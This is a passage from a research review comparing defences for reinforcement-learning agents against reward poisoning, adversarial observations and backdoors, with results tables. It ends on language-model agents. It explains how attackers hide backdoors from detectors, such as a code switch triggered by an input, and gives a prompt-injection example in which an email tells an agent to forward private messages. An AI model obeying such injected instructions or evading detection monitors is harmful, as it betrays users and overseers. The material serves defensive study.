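Here $\bar{R}$ is the true reward function, $R$ is the poisoned one, and $\rho$ is the discounted return under $R$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The target policy must outperform the others by the margin $\varepsilon_\dagger$, which is unrelated to the budget for observations.

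Suppose the car makes a single choice between a main road with a reward of 1 and a muddy track with a reward of 0. The attacker wants the track's reward to look 0.2 higher than the road's. The smallest change that does this subtracts 0.6 from the road's reward and adds 0.6 to the track's, so the car sees rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. An undefended car takes the track and receives a true reward of 0.

A defender who knows the margin can reason backwards. The true rewards must be $0.4 + \alpha$ for the main road and $0.6 - \alpha$ for the track, for some $\alpha \ge 0$. If the car takes the main road with probability $p$, its true expected reward is

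$$0.6 - 0.2p + \alpha(2p - 1)$$

If $p$ is below 0.5, a large $\alpha$ makes this as low as one likes. Otherwise the worst case is $\alpha = 0$, and the best choice is $p = 0.5$. Choosing between the roads with equal probability guarantees a reward of 0.5, which is also what the car earns here. In larger tasks, a linear-programming solver finds the corresponding policy. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards.

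A defender that doesn't know the margin can assume an upper limit for it. Any limit above the true margin gives the same policy as knowing the margin. A limit that is too low gives the attacker's target policy, and so no protection. But a generous limit lowers the agent's reward when nobody has attacked. If 0.4 and 0.6 were the true rewards, the car would still choose at random and earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.6.

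Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on two small tasks. In a navigation task with nine states, the attacker's policy scored −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. In a grid world, the scores were −1.75 and −0.70. In both tasks, the defence clearly improved on the attacker's policy whenever the assumed limit was high enough. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because it identifies altered actions by margins that match $\varepsilon_\dagger$ almost exactly. An attacker could add such noise on purpose, but would then change the rewards more than the attack requires.

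Some tasks are harder to poison than others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises which linear MDPs (those whose rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features) are vulnerable and which are intrinsically robust.

### Learning the attacker's settings

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023), the attacker can change its margin from round to round in response to the defence. In each round, the defender receives poisoned rewards, uses EXP3 to pick a value for the margin, computes a policy and learns that policy's true score. PROTECTED also uses EXP3, but to choose among policies.

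Learning which margin to use is easier than learning which policy to use because there are fewer options to try. The navigation task has 512 deterministic policies but only 20 candidate margins. Over 10,000 rounds, the EXP3 bound given earlier limits average regret per round to 0.11 for 20 options, compared with 0.80 for 512. In the experiments, an agent that learned directly among the 512 policies began to improve only very late.

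If the true rewards are random rather than chosen by an adversary, a second algorithm reduces the regret to order $T^{1/3}$ or better, depending on how quickly the attacker changes its strategy. It needs much more information, because after each round the defender must learn the true reward function and the probabilities with which the attacker chose its margin, and few real defenders would have either.

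Both algorithms also depend on knowing the form of the attack. Nika and colleagues proved that a defender who doesn't know it can have regret proportional to $T$ if the attacker switches between two forms. Their bounds are also for ordinary regret, not policy regret. For the attack that Banihashem and colleagues studied, learning the margin may not be necessary, because a defender who is sure of being attacked can assume a high limit. Learning is more useful if some rounds are clean, or if the attack has settings that the defender can't determine from the poisoned rewards.

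### Voting among separately trained policies

An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trips and can't gather new experience to check them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, give certificates for such agents that hold whatever the attacker writes into the corrupted trips. The method has three steps:

1. A hash function, which computes a number from a trip's contents, assigns each trip to one of $u$ groups.
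2. An ordinary offline algorithm trains a separate policy on each group.
3. In use, the policies vote on each action, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Because a trip's group depends only on its own contents, adding or deleting one trip affects only one policy. Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 to accelerate. Corrupting one policy can reduce the 20-vote lead by two, so braking still wins after any nine additions or deletions. Replacing a trip counts as two changes, since the old and new versions may belong to different groups.

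Some decisions have a much smaller lead, and an attacker needs to change only those. So Wu and colleagues also add up the votes over several recent states, assuming that the right action seldom changes from one moment to the next. One version uses a fixed number of states, and another picks the number that gives the largest average lead. They also certify the total reward, using a tree search like the one in CROP. In tests on three environments with three training algorithms, voting over time often improved the certificates considerably.

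The number of policies limits COPA's guarantee. An attacker who controls half the policies can decide any vote, so 50 policies can never tolerate more than about 25 changes, even if they learned from a million trips. Splitting the data into more groups raises the limit but leaves less data for each policy. The certificate for a single action shows only that corruption wouldn't have changed the action, not that the action is good.

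### Adversarial training against false rewards

Reward poisoning can also work after training if the agent uses in-context reinforcement learning. A transformer reads the record of its own states, actions and rewards in the current task and uses it to choose the next action. Its weights stay fixed, but it still learns from the record, and false rewards in the record can mislead it. Sasnauskas and colleagues apply adversarial training to this threat. Their method, AT-DPT, starts from a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which has learned to predict the best action in many different tasks. It then repeats three steps:

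1. The transformer acts in 200 tasks. Each task has its own attacker, which falsifies the reward on a share of the steps, 40% in the main experiments.
2. Reinforcement learning updates each attacker to lower the transformer's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget.
3. Supervised learning updates the transformer to predict the best action from the falsified record. An oracle that knows the task supplies the right answer.

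The main tests used bandits with five options and 500 steps. The simpler attackers add a fixed, learned amount to each option's reward. The stronger ones are transformers that react to what the agent has done so far. The table gives total regret, so lower is better. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Agent | No attack | Fixed changes | Attacker that reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
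| AT-DPT, trained against fixed changes | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT, trained against attackers that react | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| DPT without adversarial training | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| UCB variant designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

AT-DPT protects well against the kind of attacker it trained with. But when it trained against fixed changes, it had almost no protection against an attacker that reacts, and did no better than the standard algorithms. Under random changes to the rewards, both versions of AT-DPT had a regret of about 40, worse than Thompson sampling (34) and the UCB variant (32).

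In a grid world with two goals, AT-DPT earned a reward of 242 under attack and natural policy gradient, an older learning method, earned 229, each facing attackers trained against it. Natural policy gradient had first trained for 100 episodes in each new task, whereas AT-DPT started immediately. When there was no attack, adversarial training reduced the transformer's reward from 307 to 267. In a simulated 3D room, AT-DPT earned 105 and PPO earned 84 when both faced attackers trained against AT-DPT. None of the grid-world attackers reacted to the agent's behaviour during the episode, so evidence about attackers that react comes only from bandits.

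The test attackers had trained against separately trained copies of AT-DPT rather than the finished agent. This is a weaker test than freezing the agent and training a new attacker against it, as the RACER and UACER experiments did. AT-DPT is also limited by its need for an oracle to supply the right answers during training. Replacing the right answer with the second-best option on 30% of training steps raised regret under attack in the bandit test from 24 to 41.

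### Removing a trigger from what the agent observes

Backdoors call for a different kind of defence, because a backdoored agent performs well until the trigger appears. Bharti and colleagues published a provable defence in 2022. It cleans the agent's observations and leaves the policy as it is. The defender runs the agent in an environment known to be free of triggers and records the states. It then finds the directions in which those states vary, which together form the safe subspace $E$, and projects every later observation onto $E$. If the attacker adds a trigger $f$ at right angles to $E$, the projection removes it completely:

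$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s + f) = \mathrm{Proj}_E(s)$$

Suppose the car always drives along a straight east–west road. Its clean positions vary only from east to west, so the projection removes a trigger that shifts the reported position three metres north. But if the trigger is a particular spot on the road, the projection does not remove it.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies this approach to programs that control mobile networks. The defence assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, that triggered observations are bounded on average, and that the policy's output does not change too sharply with its input. Under these conditions, it fully restored performance in the paper's tests, even with only eight clean states.

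The first assumption matters most. The guarantee holds against better ways of planting a backdoor, but it fails if the trigger is made of normal states. BACKDOORL's triggers are legal moves, which probably lie within the range of states that occur in ordinary play. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) studies an attack but keeps this assumption, letting the attacker inject triggers only outside the safe subspace. The last assumption may be less likely to hold for backdoors added by editing weights, because they amplify a small signal from layer to layer. Any trace of the trigger left by an imperfect projection could be enough to activate them.

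### Searching a finished policy for triggers

A defender can also look for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which comes from image classification, searches for a small pattern that changes a network's output. PolicyCleanse searches for a sequence of opponent moves that makes the agent fail. If the search succeeds, the defender can reject the agent or retrain it. BIRD, a 2023 method, detects and removes backdoors, but it needs the agent's value network, which a customer may not have.

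*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) shows how an attacker can defeat such searches. The attacker adds a separate policy and a line of code that switches to it when the trigger appears, instead of training the backdoor into the network. Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing against this attack, but it works only if the customer can't inspect the program. BACKDOORL hides everything in the weights because its customer would notice suspicious code.

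### Detecting a backdoor step by step

PolicyGuard doesn't look for the trigger. It monitors the agent in use and flags steps that differ from its normal behaviour. First, the defender records 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment. A recurrent network summarises the states and actions, and a Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from these summaries. A Gaussian process also gives a variance for each prediction, which is small near familiar data and large elsewhere. With one noiseless data point, a common choice of similarity measure gives a variance of

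$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from that point and $\ell$ sets the scale. The variance is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$.

The model takes a whole episode as input, but a detector has only the steps taken so far during deployment. PolicyGuard therefore completes the current episode with endings from recorded episodes. It calculates the variance at the current step for each of these artificial episodes and averages the middle half of the results. A high average suggests that a backdoor is active.

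Guo and Huang tested seven games. In Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, the trigger was a small patch of pixels. In two running games, You Shall Not Pass and humanoid sumo, it was a sequence of an opponent's moves. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each cell gives the result for trained backdoors first, then for backdoors added as code.

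| Method | What it needs | Pixel triggers | Opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Action probabilities | 0.714 / 0.500 | – |
| STRIP | Action probabilities | 0.900 / 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | States and actions | 0.841 / 0.476 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | States and actions | – | 0.718 / 0.503 |
| SHINE | The complete episode | 0.819 / 0.826 | 0.796 / 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | States and actions so far | 0.856 / 0.868 | 0.859 / 0.878 |

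For backdoors added as code, the figure for Neural Cleanse comes from a version that doesn't need action probabilities. STRIP, another method from image classification, was the best detector of trained pixel backdoors but failed completely on the others. SHINE was the only competing method that worked in every setting, but it gives a result only after the episode has ended.

PolicyGuard also detected Q-Inception, a newer attack from *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with an AUROC of 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout. At a fixed threshold, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and raised false alarms on about 10% of clean steps, or around 20 in a clean 200-step episode. Guo and Huang don't test what the agent should do after an alarm.

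An attacker that knows the detector was tested in You Shall Not Pass and one of the running games. The attacker starts from the agent's normal actions and adds noise until the variance matches that of clean play. It then trains the agent to respond to the trigger with those actions. When 40% or less of the training was poisoned, the agent didn't learn the backdoor. With more poisoning the attack began to work, but the agent played much worse without the trigger and its variance rose well above the normal level.

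Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker can't combine an effective backdoor, good normal play and low variance. The test supports this for only one way of building the attack. The attacker chose low-variance actions, but the trained agent's variance was high, so the agent evidently hadn't learned to behave as the attacker intended. A stronger attacker could include the detector's score in the agent's training objective from the start, or train the backdoor to act on only one or two decisive steps.

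## Which defences hold up best when tested side by side?

Few researchers have tested defences from different families on the same task under the same attacks. Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different attackers, budgets and training times. Two studies come closest to a fair test. One compared a detector with robust learning in Atari games, and the other compared robust learning with adversarial training on simulated robots.

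### A detector against robust learning

In the 2021 paper that introduced AD3, Tekgul and colleagues compared visual foresight with the SA regulariser in Pong and Freeway under five attacks. FGSM calculates a new perturbation for every state, while the other four attacks reuse a fixed pattern. OSFW averages the gradients over the first states of an episode and adds the resulting pattern to the rest of that episode. OSFW(U) calculates the pattern once, from recorded play, and uses it in every later episode. UAP-S and UAP-O adjust a pattern until it changes the agent's action in at least 95% of recorded states. The undefended agent's state consists of four frames. UAP-S can use a different pattern for each frame, while UAP-O uses the same one for all four.

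Without an attack, both defended agents scored 21 in Pong, the highest possible score. In Freeway, the agent with visual foresight scored 32 and the SA agent 30, compared with 34 for an undefended agent. Under attack, the undefended agents scored at most −19.8 in Pong and 4 in Freeway. The table gives the defended agents' average scores over ten games.

| Game | Budget | Defence | FGSM | OSFW | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
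|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | Visual foresight | 21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| | | SA regulariser | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | 0.02 | Visual foresight | 21.0 | −19.7 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| | | SA regulariser | −14.6 | −20.5 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| | 0.05 | Visual foresight | 21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 |
| | | SA regulariser | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
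| Freeway | 0.01 | Visual foresight | 32.6 | 24.1 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
| | | SA regulariser | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| | 0.02 | Visual foresight | 32.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| | | SA regulariser | 29.8 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| | 0.05 | Visual foresight | 32.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 |
| | | SA regulariser | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

The SA agent did better than visual foresight at the smallest attack budget, 0.01. In Pong it kept a perfect score under all five attacks, while visual foresight failed completely against two of them and won only about as many points as it lost against two more. But when the budget doubled to 0.02, the SA agent lost badly under every attack. In Freeway its score fell much more gradually as the budget increased.

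Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the SA agents had trained with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. They resisted attacks of two and a half times their training budget, but in Pong they failed at five times that budget. Tekgul and colleagues report that training with a larger budget led to poor performance, so it isn't a simple fix.

Visual foresight's performance depended more on the type of attack than on the attack's size. It withstood FGSM at every budget but failed against OSFW and OSFW(U) in Pong even at the smallest budget. These two attacks may have succeeded because their fixed pattern also appears in the earlier frames the detector predicts from, so the predicted frame may contain part of the pattern. Under UAP-S in Pong, visual foresight did better at a budget of 0.02 than at 0.01, perhaps because larger perturbations are easier to detect.

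The comparison isn't entirely fair to the SA agent. The attacker knew each agent's policy network, which for the SA agent is the whole defence. The attacks on visual foresight didn't take its prediction network into account, and ones that did might have done more damage. The SA agents also used one frame per state instead of four, which makes UAP-S and UAP-O the same attack for them. None of the five attacks involves planning ahead, so the results don't show how well either defence would work against a learned attacker.

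### Six defences under 2,328 attackers

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a much larger test with learned attackers. It compared two forms of adversarial training, ATLA and PA-ATLA, with three older robust-learning methods and their own method, Advis. Every agent trained with PPO for two million steps, using a network with two layers of 64 units. The attack budgets were 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d.

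Each agent then faced 2,328 attackers (1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa). These came from 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random starts each. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200 attackers. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the return against the strongest attacker, with the standard deviation between episodes for the second return.

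| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 ± 470 | 3,261 / 869 ± 52 | 6,132 / 222 ± 1,862 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 ± 1,098 | 3,106 / 615 ± 71 | 5,781 / 1,624 ± 1,286 |
| SA regulariser | 4,903 / 3,796 ± 92 | 3,555 / 1,129 ± 917 | 6,129 / 401 ± 2,097 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 ± 533 | 3,487 / 859 ± 52 | 3,114 / 543 ± 658 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 ± 162 | 3,317 / 596 ± 499 | 6,403 / 185 ± 1,907 |
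| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 ± 729 | 2,600 / 1,569 ± 267 | 4,627 / 2,155 ± 1,463 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots, but its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah was only 83 points. Three training runs per method are too few to show whether such a small lead would recur. Among the older methods, neither adversarial training nor regularisation was consistently better. PA-ATLA, which uses adversarial training, beat all three older regularisers on Walker2d, but it came fourth of the six methods on HalfCheetah and fifth on Hopper.

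PA-ATLA's results on Walker2d again suggest overfitting to the training attacker. Its return was 4,701 against the strongest SA-RL attacker and 3,737 against the strongest PA-AD attacker, the type it had trained with, but only 1,624 against Robust Sarsa. If the test had not included Robust Sarsa, PA-ATLA would have ranked first on Walker2d by a wide margin.

Advis also loses some return when nobody attacks. On Hopper, its clean return is 955 points below the SA regulariser's, while its worst-case return is 441 points higher. If every attack were as strong as the worst one found for each agent, Advis would have a higher average return only when attacks occurred in more than 68% of episodes.

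The worst-case returns may still be too optimistic. For each attacker, Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the episode returns. It leaves out the lowest quarter, so an agent could crash in up to a quarter of episodes without affecting its score.

The way Andam and colleagues selected agents may also favour Advis slightly. They trained each method with many settings and reported the agent that did best against the full set of attackers. They tried at least 90 combinations of settings for Advis but at most 72 for the SA regulariser, so Advis had more chances to produce a good result.

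Advis had a smaller lead in further tests. With A3C, a different learning algorithm, the worst returns under Robust Sarsa on Hopper were 996 for Advis, 992 for the SA regulariser and 955 for RADIAL. The lead was clearer on Walker2d, where Advis scored 2,170, the SA regulariser 714 and RADIAL 1,726. With PPO and a budget of 0.1 on Hopper, Advis scored 1,116 and the SA regulariser 1,079.

The training times given earlier were usually shorter for robust learning. Collecting and processing data from the simulator took 2.83 of PA-ATLA's 4.57 hours, but only 0.38 hours for the SA regulariser. Advis took 1.67 hours with a batch size close to the other methods', but only 0.87 hours with five copies of the simulator running at once instead of the others' two.

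### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, changed PA-ATLA's ranking more than any other attack. It trains a new critic rather than an attacking policy. The critic estimates how much return the frozen victim will collect after each action, and the attack then searches for false observations that lead the victim to take actions with low estimates. "Sarsa" stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the data needed for each update.

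The attacker first records the victim's behaviour without interfering. It then trains the critic $Q$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \bigl(r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_t)} \bigl(Q(s_t,\hat{a}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2$$

The first term makes each estimate agree with the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the following step. The second penalises large changes in the estimate when the action changes slightly. The set $B(a_t)$ contains actions close to $a_t$ and grows during training. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum.

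The second term matters because the recordings contain only actions that the victim chose. If a car always steers between 0 and 2 degrees to the left on a certain road, the recordings have no examples of it steering 3 degrees to the left there. An ordinary critic's estimate for that action could be almost anything, so its gradient would be a poor guide for an attacker. The penalty makes the estimate change smoothly from recorded actions to nearby ones.

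Finally, the attacker looks for the false observation within its budget that gives the lowest $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$. The best value of $\lambda$ varies, so Zhang and colleagues tried several and kept the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$, six learning rates and four settings for how quickly the critic's training targets change.

Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and robot in the large test. SA-RL did so in seven and PA-AD in one, although more than half of the attackers used PA-AD. This fits PA-AD's design, which helps most when observations are large.

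### How the choice of attackers affects the ranking

A learned attacker can fail because the agent is robust or because the attacker was trained badly. Andam and colleagues tested six defences against 432 configurations of PA-AD to find out whether one good set of attacker settings would suit every defence. For each defence, they listed the 5% of configurations (about 22) that most reduced the defended agent's return. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 22 shared four entries, their similarity would be $4/40 = 0.1$.

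The lists overlapped little. An attacker tuned against the SA regulariser may therefore do little damage to an ATLA agent, even if that agent has serious weaknesses. Tuning attacks against a new method and reusing the settings on older ones will underestimate the new method's relative robustness, and the reverse mistake will exaggerate it. Peng and colleagues found a similar effect with adversarial policies, when PATROL's success rate dropped sharply against attackers retrained with a different number of bystanders.

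The way a researcher summarises the results matters too. Andam and colleagues found that the mean and median both favoured an agent that failed catastrophically against a few attackers over one that never did. They therefore also report the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return against the most damaging share $\alpha$ of attackers. If $J_{(1)}$ is the lowest return, $J_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on for $N$ attackers, then

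$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} J_{(i)}$$

Suppose agent A has a return of 4,000 against 98 of 100 attackers and 0 against the other two, while agent B has a return of 3,500 against all 100.

| Agent | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 5% | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,920 | 3,600 | 2,400 | 0 |
| B | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

Agent A looks better on the first two measures and worse on the last two. Similarly, on Walker2d, Advis had a higher CVaR than the SA regulariser for the worst 2% of attackers (about 47) or fewer, but a lower one for larger shares. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis had the higher CVaR for every share from 1% to 10%.

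CVaR depends on which attackers the researcher includes. Adding 1,000 weak attackers to the test would raise an agent's CVaR without making the agent more robust, but adding attackers can't raise the lowest return. CVaR suits a developer who expects attackers with limited skill or time. The lowest return is more relevant if an attacker can try thousands of settings on a copy of the agent.

According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, testing one method this thoroughly on one robot takes about 1,382 processor-hours, far more than training it. To see whether a random search could save time, Andam and colleagues drew between 7 and 56 Robust Sarsa configurations at random and used them to attack PA-ATLA. Larger samples came closer to the strongest attack from the full search, but none beat it.

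Even this test covers a narrow range of attacks, because all the attackers alter observations within the usual budget. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) cites Korkmaz's evidence that robustly trained agents still have sensitive directions, as well as work in which attacks linked across time further reduced such agents' performance.

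### Combining regularisers

Earlier studies often added the SA regulariser to WocaR-RL, RADIAL or ATLA, but in the large test Andam and colleagues removed it to measure what each method contributes alone. This may explain why WocaR-RL did so badly. It had a higher worst-case return than PA-ATLA on all four robots in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but a lower one on all three robots in the large test.

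*A Unified and Constrained View*, by the same three researchers, restores the regulariser to WocaR-RL and RADIAL, then tests both against the same types and numbers of attackers. The table lists their worst-case returns and those of Advis, from the first paper.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regulariser alone | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
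| WocaR-RL with SA | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with SA | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

On Walker2d, the combinations had far higher worst-case returns than either of their parts. The SA regulariser and WocaR-RL scored 401 and 185 alone but 4,444 together. Adding the regulariser to WocaR-RL raised training time only from 2.49 to 2.76 hours. However, the clean return on Walker2d fell from 6,403 to 4,800.

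On Hopper, most of the robustness seems to come from the SA regulariser. WocaR-RL with SA scored 22 points more than the SA regulariser alone, and RADIAL with SA scored 75 points less. The gains from combining defences look large only because the paper compares each combination with WocaR-RL or RADIAL alone.

Both combinations of older methods also beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Advis therefore came first in its own paper partly because its competitors were tested without the regulariser. The RaC methods, which adjust the penalty's weight during training, had the highest worst-case return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but not every version improved on the method it started from. RaC-Radial scored 300 points less than RADIAL on HalfCheetah, and RaC-SA scored 55 less than the SA regulariser on Hopper. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial's lead of 200 points over WocaR-RL with SA is small compared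 with the standard deviations of 1,333 and 842.

The two papers are not independent evidence. They report identical figures for the SA regulariser, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, which implies that they use the same runs, and each tests its authors' own new methods. Neither tests ATLA or PA-ATLA with the SA regulariser, although adding it to ATLA with memory greatly raised the worst-case return on Ant in the 2021 experiments. The results support combining regularisers, but they can't show whether the best version of robust learning beats the best version of adversarial training.

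### Averaging several filters

Run-time defences can also work better together than alone. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, pass each observation of a simulated car through three filters and average the results. The first filter adds a little random noise. The second compresses the observation and reconstructs it with an autoencoder, a network trained on 5,000 clean observations. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main directions in which clean observations vary. The defence does not change the policy, a DQN agent trained for 6,000 episodes.

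The car drove 100 episodes on a motorway and 100 in a merging task while FGSM perturbed its observations. Each cell gives the average reward, then the collision rate.

| Defence | Motorway | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 30.63 / 0.03 | 11.93 / 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 / 0.50 | 2.90 / 0.69 |
| Random noise | 6.57 / 0.25 | 7.85 / 0.39 |
| Autoencoder | 6.94 / 0.24 | 7.83 / 0.39 |
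| PCA | 7.15 / 0.26 | 8.07 / 0.39 |
| All three, averaged | 18.38 / 0.09 | 11.49 / 0.02 |

Averaging the three filters' outputs recovered about half of the reward lost on the motorway and 95% of the reward lost in the merging task. The collision rate on the motorway was still three times as high as without an attack. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter can make up for the others' failures. Averaging would reduce the filters' errors if those errors are largely unrelated. But the noise filter doesn't remove the perturbation, so roughly a third of it would remain in the average even if the other two filters removed it completely.

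This is an easy test because the FGSM attack targeted the policy without accounting for the filters. An adaptive attacker could calculate gradients through the autoencoder and PCA and average them over many draws of the random noise. Mohan and colleagues plan to test stronger attacks and to combine the filters with robust training.

### Adding a detector to a robust policy

Tekgul and colleagues suggest combining AD3, their detector based on sequences of actions, with a defence that preserves the return. But they tested each defence separately in their Pong experiment. With a perturbation budget of 0.02, the SA agent lost 90% of its games under FGSM and all its games under the other four attacks. Visual foresight lost every game under OSFW and OSFW(U), 30% under UAP-O and none under the other two. AD3 lost none, but only because suspended games didn't count as losses.

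Comparing defences by the number of lost games favours detection because it doesn't penalise stopping. At a budget of 0.01, the SA agent finished every game with a perfect score, which is better than stopping. Schott and colleagues note that skipping suspicious observations suits systems that receive observations continuously and don't have to act on each one.

The two defences might complement each other. While the SA agent resists an attack, its actions should stay close to normal, so AD3 should not stop the game. If a larger attack overcame the SA agent, its actions would change and AD3 might detect the change. AD3 would first need new recordings of the SA agent's normal play. An attacker might still find a few harmful actions that barely affect AD3's statistics. There seems to be no published test of this combination against an attacker that knows both parts.

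Sun and Zheng's work comes closer to a side-by-side test. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* describes their 2024 system as combining a pessimistic policy with estimates of the true state and a diffusion model that cleans observations. The system therefore combines robust learning with a run-time defence, although cleaning observations is not the same as detecting attacks.

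### Evidence for each family

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to test all three families against attackers adapted to each defence. Surveys such as that of Wu and colleagues review the families separately. The families are hard to compare partly because researchers have tested many detectors on Atari games, where actions are discrete, whereas most recent comparisons of training methods use robots with continuous actions. The detector AD3, for instance, relies on counts of discrete actions, so it would need changes before it could monitor the Hopper robot.

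Comparisons can mislead even when the robot is the same. Xiong and colleagues' detector and denoiser gave a PPO agent a return of 3,068 on Hopper under the SA-RL attack, almost twice Advis's worst-case return of 1,569. But that attack did not take the detector and denoiser into account, whereas Advis's figure is the lowest return found by 2,328 attackers trained against the defended policy. A fair test would train an equally large set of attackers against the complete system, including its response to an alarm, and measure the return over whole episodes.

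The table brings together the evidence for each family. "Built against the defence" includes learned attackers only if they trained against the whole defence.

| Family and threat | Static attacker | Attacker built against the defence | Attacker that changes during deployment | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, false observations | Often strong against the attack used in training | Mixed: worst returns of 343 (ATLA) and 1,934 (PA-ATLA) on HalfCheetah | PROTECTED stayed ahead of fixed policies on Ant, but the attacker didn't react to it | 2.5 to 4.6 hours, with extra simulator runs | Overfitting to the training attacker |
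| Adversarial training, another player | Go programs beat most earlier attackers | Weak: new attackers won up to 91% of games | No direct test | Many rounds of training for both players | New strategies |
| Robust learning, false observations | Perfect Pong score at a budget of 0.01, heavy losses at 0.02 | Strongest results so far, especially with combined regularisers | WocaR-RL did worse than PROTECTED on Ant | 0.9 to 3.2 hours | Larger or different changes to observations |
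| Robust learning, corrupted training data | Guarantees for limited corruption | The same guarantees, if the attacker meets their assumptions | Some guarantees allow changing attacks, but not endless corruption | Less data per policy, or many more episodes | Corruption beyond the assumed limit |
| Detection, false observations | Near-perfect in some games | The curvature test's average detection rate fell from 86% to 63%; illusory attacks raised few extra alarms | One switching test, using random noise and bias | Often little computation in use, but needs clean recordings | Missed attacks, or no safe response to an alarm |
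| Detection, backdoors | PolicyGuard had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 | One type of attacker failed to hide an effective backdoor | No direct test | 20,000 clean episodes | False alarms on about 10% of clean steps |

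## Do the same patterns appear in language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning?

A language model is a neural network that generates text. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it call tools, for example to search the web, open a file or send an email. They often train it on such tasks with reinforcement learning. The model is the policy. It observes the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far, and its action is the next reply or tool call. As with a robot, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task.

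The main attack on these agents' observations is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads during its task. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the latest email, and that email contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger, the agent may obey the sender instead of the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, explains that current models don't reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only read.

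### What replaces the attack budget

The attack budget $\varepsilon$ has no natural counterpart in text, because deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting a whole page may leave its meaning unchanged. The agent can't ignore the page, because it also contains the values and buttons that the task requires, as Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvSim2Real*.

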